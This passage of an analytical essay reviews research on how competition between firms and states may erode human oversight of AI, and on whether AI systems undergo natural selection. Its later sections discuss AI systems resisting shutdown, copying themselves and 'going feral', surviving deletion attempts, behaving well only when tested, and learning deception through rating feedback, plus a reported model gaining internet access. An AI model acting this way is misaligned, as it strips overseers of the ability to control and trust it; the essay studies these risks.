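Other 2023 judgments are less out of date. The trend for existential technology was rated "mixed", partly because countries had reduced their stocks of warheads. Globaia now reports that reductions are slowing and programs to modernize the weapons are expanding, so "growing" is a better description. For infrastructure, "mixed" still fits, because Globaia reports that investment in clean energy has caught up with investment in fossil fuels, while *Expert Assessment* warns that AI can prolong the use of fossil fuels by making existing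 industries more efficient. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues put warming so far at 0.8°C, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already put it at about 1.1°C in 2021. The outdated figure doesn't affect the rating for overshoot, which was already in the last phase.

Later work treats AI as part of many traps. *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis*, a preprint that applies the whole framework to AI, concludes that AI intensifies growth-for-growth, infrastructure lock-in, arms races and people's separation from nature. It also finds that AI may help with ecological research and make some activities more efficient. By connecting AI to arms races and the pursuit of growth, the preprint links it more closely to competition than the 2023 paper did.

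The original group has since studied how well societies can respond to the traps. Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and colleagues (2026), in *Both adaptive and transformative capacities are necessary to navigate global polycrisis*, compared the traps with 23 abilities that help societies adapt or change course, and found that many of them can counter some traps but are also vulnerable to them. Only one, the ability to choose which innovations to support, directly addresses technological autonomy, and none directly addresses overshoot. The researchers took the abilities from two lists published in 2003 and 2014, which may partly explain the shortage. Those lists drew mostly on small and medium-sized cases of people managing ecosystems, and they long predate today's AI systems.

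## Why competition between firms and states may reduce human oversight of AI

The traps framework helps explain why societies may find it hard to stop relying on AI, but not why organizations would stop checking it. There are two main explanations for reduced checking. One is that oversight takes time and money, so organizations that cut it gain an advantage over those that keep it. The other is that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's labor, taxes and consent, and AI weakens that need.

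Either explanation could be right without the other. Rival hospitals might stop checking AI diagnoses while employing as many doctors as before. A government with no rivals could stop listening to its citizens once machines produced all its revenue.

### Losing ground by holding back

Bostrom (2004) gives an early version of the argument about costs in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines people who have copied their minds into computers and can buy specialized thinking from one another. One of them might rent a module to do arithmetic, and later another to make personal decisions. Some would rather think for themselves, and Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient, so the others outcompete them over time. The hobbyists might die out, or survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

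A country could protect its hobbyists, for example by taxing outsourcing. But countries compete too, and Bostrom expects those that put output first to pull ahead. A country that expected this might drop its protections before it fell behind. Counting failed states or firms would miss this effect of competition.

Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control this kind of evolution. Even a stable alliance of leading powers would qualify. He doesn't predict that the hobbyists will lose. The argument that they will depends on outsourcing being more efficient, and he allows that the best arrangement might still be a bundle of abilities much like a human mind.

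*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that could exist soon. In war, AI can process information faster than officers can. If one side lets AI make decisions, the fighting speeds up, and the other side must do the same to keep pace. Both sides might prefer less automation, but neither trusts the other to hold back.

Competition could lead military leaders to accept enormous risks. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who think that more autonomous weapons carry a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who see defeat as no better than extinction will choose the weapons. But if the enemy reasons the same way, neither side gains much advantage and everyone faces the risk of losing control of AI.

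For companies, Hendrycks and colleagues cite past industrial disasters as precedents. Ford, losing customers to imported cars, developed the Pinto in only 25 months, and the car's gas tank could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a pesticide plant whose owner had cut maintenance and training leaked gas that killed thousands.

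These cases show that companies under pressure neglect safety, but not all of them show that rivals were the reason. The owner of the Bhopal plant was cutting costs as profits fell, and a monopoly losing money might have done the same. Boeing is a better example of the effect of competition because it was hurrying to match a particular rival.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. The model has these quantities:

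- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and $\mu$. If $\mu$ is large, skill mostly decides the race and skipping precautions helps little.
- $s$ is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- $e$ is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

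The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1-e$ if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If the teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, each chooses:

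$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than a win by another team, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which is an expected loss of $\varepsilon/n$. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal.

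This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with $\mu=2$. The percentages are the chance of a disaster.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e=1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, $e=0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |

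More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model. More surprisingly, information raises it too. When the teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes just enough risk to discourage the runner-up, so close races are dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risk, and the danger arises when every team is weak.

The exception to that last case is when skill matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it more likely that at least one is able to win without taking risks. With $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. AI companies can test one another's released models but not the ones still in development, so their situation probably lies between the last two columns.

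In this model, every team understands the danger and would suffer from it, so the teams face a collective action problem like the fishers'. The weakest assumption may be that precautions always slow a team down, because testing an AI system can find faults that would have forced the company to withdraw it later. The model also assumes a single race that one team wins outright, so it is of little use for understanding companies that share a market for years.

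### A race in which companies copy one another

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best move. In an evolutionary model, companies instead copy whichever strategy earns more, which is closer to cultural selection. Han and colleagues introduced such a model for AI in *To regulate or not* (2019) and have since extended it several times.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which companies need about $W$ rounds of development to win a prize $B$. A safe company pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed $s$, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Two safe companies finish together and split the prize, while an unsafe company racing a safe one finishes sooner and takes the whole prize.

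Suppose unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but run a 50% risk of disaster, and ignore the cost of safety and any profits along the way. In units of $B/W$, the prize per round, two safe companies earn 0.5 each. A safe company that meets an unsafe one earns nothing, and its rival earns 1.5 if it avoids disaster. Two unsafe companies earn 0.75 each if they avoid disaster. If half of all companies are safe and they meet at random, safe ones earn 0.25 on average and unsafe ones 0.56, so others copy the unsafe ones. Once every company is unsafe, the average is 0.375, less than the 0.5 each would have earned if all had stayed safe.

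With these payoffs, companies end up in this position whenever the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safe companies do better even when half of their rivals are unsafe. Below 33%, companies earn more if they all take the risk. Han (2020) describes the same three regions in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* and regards risk-taking in the low-risk region as best for society too. But the model includes only the effects on companies. If a disaster also harmed bystanders, as at Bhopal, society could be worse off even where the companies gained.

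The two models apply to different dangers. In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster ruins only the company that took the risk, as a faulty product might. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it ruins everyone, including careful teams, as a loss of control over very powerful AI might.

Researchers have also studied how people behave in such a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version from Domingos and Han in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe choices raise the chance that the company loses everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices.

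If companies behave the same way, the greatest danger may come from those that are losing. However, companies, unlike players in an experiment, have regulators, customers and staff who might object.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument about dependence. It argues that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

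Some researchers think people now influence large institutions both explicitly, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need people to function. A government that starves its workers loses its tax revenue, and a company that mistreats its engineers may lose them. If AI can do the work, institutions lose this reason to treat people well.

In the economy, AI first replaces workers and then the people who make business decisions. As wages shrink, people have less power as customers. Companies also have less reason to make what people need if they trade mostly with other companies run by AI.

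AI changes culture by producing more and more of what people read, watch and talk about. Cultures have always depended on people to keep them going, so a way of life that left its followers sick or idle would weaken the group that practiced it. In this way, cultural group selection worked in people's favor. If machines do the work instead, a group could adopt beliefs that are terrible for its members and still grow richer and stronger.

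The state could come to rely on AI for revenue, administration and security. Politicians might still sign laws while AI systems advise on, draft and implement them. Such a state could be very efficient and have little need for public participation.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that favor it, and people surrounded by AI-made content may come to see the result as progress. People who try to use one kind of influence to protect another may find that both have weakened.

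Competition pushes firms and countries to replace people with AI sooner, because those that keep people in jobs that AI does better fall behind. But even a world government with no competitors might neglect people it didn't need.

The closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state that taxes AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments rely more on oil money than on their citizens' work. Its claim that most people in such countries live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are wealthy and spend heavily on their citizens. But people in both countries have little say over who rules them, so the comparison is better evidence that citizens would lose influence than that they would lose income. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it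 found any and remains one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may make a large difference.

### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's detailed notes, accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own capital. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to human owners. If they are paid, governments can tax them. Inequality might become extreme, but some people would remain in charge.

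In the discussion that followed, one of the paper's co-authors replied that ownership and taxation both depend on the state, so people would need the state's protection even more than they do now. Another participant added that workers who lose their savings can earn more, but pensioners who lose their pensions may have nothing. In 2004, Bostrom had raised a related worry that powerful newcomers might rob the old owners outright or influence governments to pass unfair laws.

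Owners may also lose control of what they own. The co-author's example is the British tax office, which collects money in the King's name although he has little say in how the government spends it. The example does show that someone can hold formal title without real control, but a third participant objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II.

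On culture, the critic argues that people with money will decide what AI produces. The critic also expects those who fall for harmful content to do visibly badly, and others to copy people who are flourishing. The co-author answers that culture shapes what people want. The critic's argument seems stronger for harms that show up quickly, like an addiction that makes someone lose their job, than for a habit that makes people successful now and harms everyone decades later.

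The critic also asks why a few dozen people at the top of the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would allow a loss of control. They could ask their AI systems where things were heading and agree to stop. The critic thinks these leaders would fail only if the systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems didn't reliably pursue what people intended. Even then, the critic worries more about AI systems seeking power outright. The critic's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

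Supporters of the paper doubt that leaders have this much freedom. The head of a government or large company often serves the institution more than they command it, and the institution's AI systems may serve it too. Leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and once some accept, others have to do the same to keep up. The critic tried to make the best case for this view by imagining a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and a public that preferred flattering AI to truthful AI. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still not very likely.

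This dispute is partly about whose oversight matters. If a small elite keeps control of AI, humanity still has control even though most people have lost it. Giving up a check on AI also isn't always a loss. The critic points out that a well-aligned system that is wiser than people might carry out their wishes better than they could. That seems right, but people would still need a way to find out whether a system deserved such trust.

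Other critics think the theory leaves out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts like this one for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for showing a society sliding toward disaster without serious opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of AI agents, also expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

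Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes count for less when the state doesn't need the voters. Much then depends on whether people demand protection while they still have jobs, savings and working elections. The critic thinks a gradual danger leaves time for this. But people might not see the need while things are going well, as in other traps where harm builds up unnoticed.

### How much work AI companies hand over

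AI companies may show both effects. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

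Some of the tasks OpenAI's agents receive would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI (2026) estimates in *Research acceleration* that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

These numbers measure delegation, and people can still oversee delegated work if they check the results. Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing, but each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so each line almost certainly gets less human checking, and any checking of the code people don't read must be automated. Good automated tests could still make the code safer overall.

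It isn't clear how much of this is due to competition. A company with no rivals would also want cheap code, and would have much the same reason not to pay people to read all of it. Competition probably makes companies adopt AI sooner and check it less, but we can't tell that from adoption alone. Better evidence would come from comparing how carefully similar companies check AI's work in competitive and protected markets.

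The companies also still need people, though less than before. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves its models. As long as staff are hard to replace, they can press for caution or leave. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how safety-minded employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. A company whose AI did nearly all the research would lose less from such a departure, which is a small-scale example of the argument about dependence.

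### Dropping a promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that critics of the company raised the decision again in a statement that November. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, organized the statement, so it comes from people who already held the theory about AI races.

The decision fits the theory well, because a company that pauses alone is like a fisher who stops overfishing alone.

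However, other causes could have produced the same decision. A pause loses a company revenue even when it has no rivals, and a company might find an old promise too vague to apply to new models. A company that drops a promise can also still test its models as carefully as before. The decision shows that Anthropic no longer wanted to commit to stopping alone. Showing that competition reduced oversight would require evidence that Anthropic then ran weaker tests or released a model it would previously have held back.

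An earlier change at OpenAI is more clearly linked to competition. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with better-funded competitors. They add that Anthropic, whose founders meant it to be more careful, also came to see selling products as necessary. Both cases concern funding and corporate structure more than oversight of AI systems, but a company that depends on investors has more reason to worry about delays.

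### Armed forces

War is the clearest case of competition working against oversight, because an enemy can attack the communications that oversight depends on. If the enemy jams the radio signal, a pilot can no longer steer a drone, but a drone that can finish the attack alone keeps going. By 2025 both Russia and Ukraine were using drones that could follow a target by themselves after losing contact, although a person usually still chose the target.

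Hendrycks and colleagues describe earlier steps toward less human oversight. In Libya in 2020, a drone that needed no human operator probably attacked retreating forces, and in 2021 Israel used a swarm of AI-guided drones. They also cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, an American system that would block cyberattacks automatically and might one day strike back without human approval.

Armies have other reasons to automate, including lower costs and fewer dead soldiers, which would apply even against a weak enemy that couldn't jam signals. Armies also don't automate everything that might give them an advantage. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides can see that a mistake in that decision could destroy the country that made it.

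### When oversight pays

Competition can also reward careful companies, because hospitals want accurate diagnostic software and banks want AI systems that don't lose their customers' money. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between developers and users who decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it. Developers do better in the long run by building safely if unsafe behavior is punished strongly, but when punishment is weak, unsafe developers can survive and even displace safe ones.

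Liability is one such punishment. Ford's president had been fond of saying that safety doesn't sell, and a jury held the company responsible for deaths in the Pinto, but the verdict came too late to prevent them. Lawsuits and lost customers work best against harms that are easy to trace to one product, and they are little use against a disaster after which no lawsuit is possible.

AI developers may also have more to fear from their own mistakes than Cold War governments did. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that many of the worst risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users. If so, the model by Han and colleagues, in which a disaster ruins the company that took the risk, is more realistic than it might seem. The same review notes that most existing models assume the winner takes everything. Where several companies can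 do well in one market, they lose less by coming second and have less reason to cut corners on safety.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 somewhat supports this more hopeful view. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When work resumed, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In August, Axios had reported that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks.

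A simple version of the race theory, in which any company that slows down is eliminated, can't explain these pauses. They fit the theory better if it includes the damage a failure does to the company itself. OpenAI paused in September after an incident of its own, so its reputation was at stake. The pause also lasted only eleven days. A pause of several months, long enough for a rival to release a better model, would be a much harder test.

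## Whether AI systems themselves undergo natural selection

In the AI races described above, the competitors are the companies and states that build AI. Hendrycks thinks selection also acts on the AI systems themselves. If some systems spread more widely than others and pass on their features, the systems best at spreading will come to dominate, and these may not be the best for people. His critics reply that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and that breeding has made many dogs gentler.

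### How AI systems meet the three conditions

Natural selection needs variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Hendrycks argues that AI systems have all three.

AI systems vary because users want different things. A hospital, an army and an advertising agency will each adapt AI systems to their work and set different limits on them. One company may tell its system never to break the law, while a less careful competitor tells its system only to avoid getting caught breaking it. Hendrycks therefore expects a large and varied population of AI systems, not a single one that suddenly takes over the world.

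Heredity requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Developers often modify an existing model. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and methods that worked before. Rapid progress doesn't prevent heredity, because each version can still resemble the one just before it.

Hendrycks treats fitness as how widely a system spreads, and uses web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites, and people stopped using it. Microsoft then moved to a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so that technology now spreads through a rival's product too.

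These premises are hard to dispute, and Hendrycks's main critics accept them. But browsers and car designs meet the same conditions, so meeting them doesn't make a technology dangerous. Hendrycks also needs the premises that some traits harmful to people help an AI system spread and that people will fail to select against those traits.

He gives several examples of such traits. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is, if buyers can't tell the difference. A company can easily switch off a system that does one small job, but not one that runs its payroll, scheduling and customer service, so deeply embedded systems last longer. A system that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, which encourages others to adopt it. And a system willing to break the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that always obeys it.

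The last example is the weakest. Extra options are an advantage only if nobody else reacts to them. A bank, for example, might pay more for a system that reliably obeys the law, since the bank would have to pay the fines for any violations.

The premise that people won't select against harmful traits depends on competition. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Developers accepted systems they understood less well in return for better performance, and Hendrycks expects competition to keep pushing them in that direction. Developers chose learning systems for what they could do, so this history is evidence that oversight has become harder, but not that AI systems have acquired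 traits that serve their own spread.

Hendrycks also argues that human choice changes little. Companies decide which systems to keep, but competition limits their options, so in practice much of the selection comes from market pressure. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that people may try to remove a harmful trait only after coming to depend on the systems that have it.

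### What Hendrycks means by "selfish"

Hendrycks predicts that the most successful AI systems will be selfish. He calls behavior selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. An animal's information is mainly in its genes, and an AI system's would include its code.

Selfishness in this sense requires no intention. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat both. This behavior spread because flukes that did it left more descendants. Unlike the everyday definition, this one also counts helping similar agents as selfish. A bee that dies defending its hive spreads the genes it shares with its relatives, and an AI system that helped other AI systems but not people would be selfish in the same way.

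Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly enough to include an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, even if the system has no concept of humans. By that standard, a spreadsheet program that replaces bookkeepers is selfish, and a world full of selfish AI could just be a highly automated one. The more frightening outcome requires systems that deceive people, seize resources or resist being switched off. Hendrycks notes that selfishness needn't involve seeking power or self-preservation, so the claim that AI systems will have those traits needs a separate argument.

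Evolution has also produced a lot of cooperation, and AI systems might in principle evolve to help people. Hendrycks considers the usual routes and doubts that they will work here:

- Kin selection favors helping those who carry the same information, and people don't carry an AI system's code. In Hamilton's rule, the relatedness between a person and an AI system is close to zero. (Hendrycks states the rule the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect his point.)
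- Selection between groups favors cooperation with members who contribute. Once people contribute nothing, groups made up only of AI systems should do better, and they may treat outsiders badly.
- Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. People seldom trade favors with ravens, and very capable AI systems may have as little reason to trade with us.

He also does not expect intelligence to make AI systems kind. Even if moral truths exist and a clever system could discover them, those truths might not be in people's favor, and the system might not act on them.

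The argument about reciprocity concerns a future in which people have nothing to offer AI systems. At present, people decide which systems to copy, and being copied is the only thing that counts as success in Hendrycks's theory. As long as people make that decision, a system that serves them well should spread.

### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this control over copying. They agree that AI systems meet the three conditions, but they think populations that meet them can still differ enormously in how Darwinian they are.

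This idea comes from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in an imaginary "Darwinian space". Each dimension is one way a population can resemble or differ from a textbook case of natural selection. This table compares the two on the dimensions that matter most for AI.

| | Textbook natural selection | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes by developers |
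| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Source of inherited features | A few parents | Many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| What decides which variants spread | Surroundings, with no foresight | People with some foresight |

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Someone who can predict what a change will do, and who wants a particular result, can produce traits that would never survive in the wild.

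Domesticated animals are their main example. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Dogs qualify better because owners often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Many breeds have become gentle and obedient. Dogs also meet the three conditions, yet selection has made them less selfish.

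By this test, today's AI systems are domesticated. Developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw. For example, GPT-5 exists because OpenAI built it, not because GPT-4 reproduced while competing with other models in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses a minimal meaning, which requires only three conditions, to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, and then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of selection without foresight. I think this criticism succeeds against the claim that the three conditions alone make selfish AI likely. It doesn't answer his further claim that competition leaves companies little real choice.

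Boudry and Friederich compare AI with other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and an airline that neglects it can go out of business. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under competition. But competition can also make flying less safe, as when Boeing rushed an airliner, so the outcome depends on what buyers and regulators can see and punish.

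They admit that AI is a harder case. It has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators have to consider more ways it could fail, and engineers don't fully understand how it works. They compare this to plant breeding before genetics, when a harmless variety of potato could turn poisonous because a dormant gene became active again.

The analogy with breeding also combines controlling reproduction with foreseeing the results, but a developer can do the first without the second. Suppose a company controls every copy of its chatbot and keeps the versions that users rate most highly. If users give flattering answers high ratings, each version will flatter them more, although nobody at the company wanted that. Darwin called something similar unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favoring certain animals without intending to change it. Much AI development probably falls between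 deliberate breeding and blind selection.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, even when breeders get the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could select AI systems for killing.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could develop animal-like drives and resist anyone who tried to switch them off if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They call this "going feral", the term for domesticated animals returning to living and breeding without people. Animals can do this even though domestication often makes them less fit for life in the wild, as the review *Getting Back to Nature* notes.

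Even escaped systems might not evolve blindly. A very intelligent one might design its successors deliberately, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selection for selfishness in that case. This is little reassurance for people, though, because the successors would serve whatever purposes that system had.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI in the journal *PNAS*. Szathmáry also wrote, with Waring and Wood, the argument that competition between societies may keep them from caring for the planet they share.

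The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways this could happen. In the breeder scenario, people set the standard for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone controlling it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry notes that this is essentially the distinction he and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral AI.

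Both sides agree that developers use evolution as breeders do, for example by generating many versions of a system's instructions and keeping those that work best. They disagree about how to classify newer methods such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites itself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is a form of breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions have successors. He seems right about this case, though a program that also chose its own tests would be much harder to classify.

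Evolution could also work faster in AI than in nature because AI systems can pass on what they learn. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built at work, but if one hospital's AI system learned to read a new kind of scan, a developer could copy it to a thousand other hospitals the same day. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that such systems could improve by design instead of waiting for a useful mutation. They could also borrow from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria. An AI system might similarly work out what it needs to survive, then find the code and add it.

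Boudry and Friederich cite borrowing and deliberate design as reasons to consider AI evolution less Darwinian, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite them as reasons to fear it more. Both views can be correct, because borrowing and design speed up adaptation to whatever determines which systems spread. If people select AI systems as breeders select animals, the systems adapt faster to what people ask for. In an ecosystem, they adapt faster to whatever helps them survive.

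### Why breeding may fail

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI could become dangerous even while people control its reproduction. Farmers have bred cows to give more milk, which doesn't help the cows escape, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help the systems escape human control. Each improvement in intelligence could therefore weaken people's control over how AI reproduces.

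Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. This is a poor comparison, because a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent that can write software and send email has many more ways to get around a restriction. Boudry's better point is that an AI able to escape won't necessarily try to. He thinks an urge to dominate has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

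The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research observes that harmful manipulation doesn't require intelligence. The rabies virus changes the behavior of the mammals it infects, though it has no mind. The example supports the claim that evolved AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. But the virus evolved in the wild, so it is weak evidence about systems that people breed.

Another worry is that no single breeder controls the selection of AI systems. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer has released it for download. The developer might select for obedience, but a social media platform might then select for holding users' attention, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred plants and animals without a central plan. Their tastes differed, so breeds developed in many directions.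 He expects the same variety to make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish. The harm a criminal's AI does would also come from the criminal's aims, not from blind evolution.

Boudry is right that having many breeders isn't the same as having none, but variety protects people less well against accidents and sabotage. If ten thousand groups can modify a capable model, a single group could release a version that copies itself.

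Once such systems were loose, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove. Suppose defenders delete 99 of every 100 unauthorized copies. The remaining copy may have survived by luck, but it may also have been harder to find, in which case its own copies will be harder to find too. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that any imperfect method of control selects for ways around it, and Boudry agrees.

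### Judging systems by their behavior

Boudry turned his objections into a short commentary for *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry answered them in *What Does AI Want?* on his website.

Müller and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by what they do, without understanding how they work inside. Testers may then miss a very rare but disastrous failure. Making a system useful also conflicts with keeping it easy to control, which makes such failures more likely.

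Boudry accepts that this is a risk but says it is an old one. People bred dogs for thousands of years by looking at them, without knowing any genetics, and it generally went well.

The comparison with dogs understates the problem, because people use an AI system on a much larger scale than any one dog. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers give it 100 million tasks, about 100 will end in disaster. An AI system might also work out that it is being tested, which a dog can't do. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, and such a system could behave well only when doing so would help it pass a test.

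Still, Müller and colleagues may be too pessimistic in saying that people will inevitably judge AI systems by their behavior. Researchers have made some progress in reading what happens inside AI models, as Boudry and Friederich mention, whereas dog breeders had no comparable method.

### Whether deception needs a stake in survival

Müller and colleagues consider deception especially dangerous because it gives an AI system leverage over people. The system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variation, and so bring about the ecosystem scenario. They think this could happen whether the deception evolved or emerged from training.

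Boudry doubts that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense, in which the deceiver gains something from the false signal. A moth whose wings imitate something else has no intentions, but the genes for those wings spread because the imitation works. Boudry claims that a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools people. The model learned from human writing, so it produces lies where a human character would lie, just as it can write a love letter without being in love.

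More generally, Boudry argues that an animal has lasting drives tied to its own survival, whereas a program has a narrow target that someone gave it. He expects a language model that nobody prompts to stay idle forever. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that run briefly and then stop, with no lasting agent whose survival could be at stake.

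This argument fits a chatbot better than an agent left running on a long task. It also overlooks selection from one model to the next. One conversation doesn't affect a model's future, but developers build their next model partly on what worked in the last one. If people rate a convincing false answer above an honest "I don't know", their ratings will favor whatever produced it, and later models may give more such answers. Deceptive habits can therefore spread even if models have no desires, through the same kind of feedback that spreads a moth's wing pattern.

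Boudry's partial answer is that AI companies retrain models when they find them deceiving people, so deception should reduce a model's chance of having successors. He cites improving scores on tests of whether models do what their makers intend. But companies can select only against deception they notice. If some kinds are hard to detect, they will remain, and the better scores could partly reflect undetected deception.

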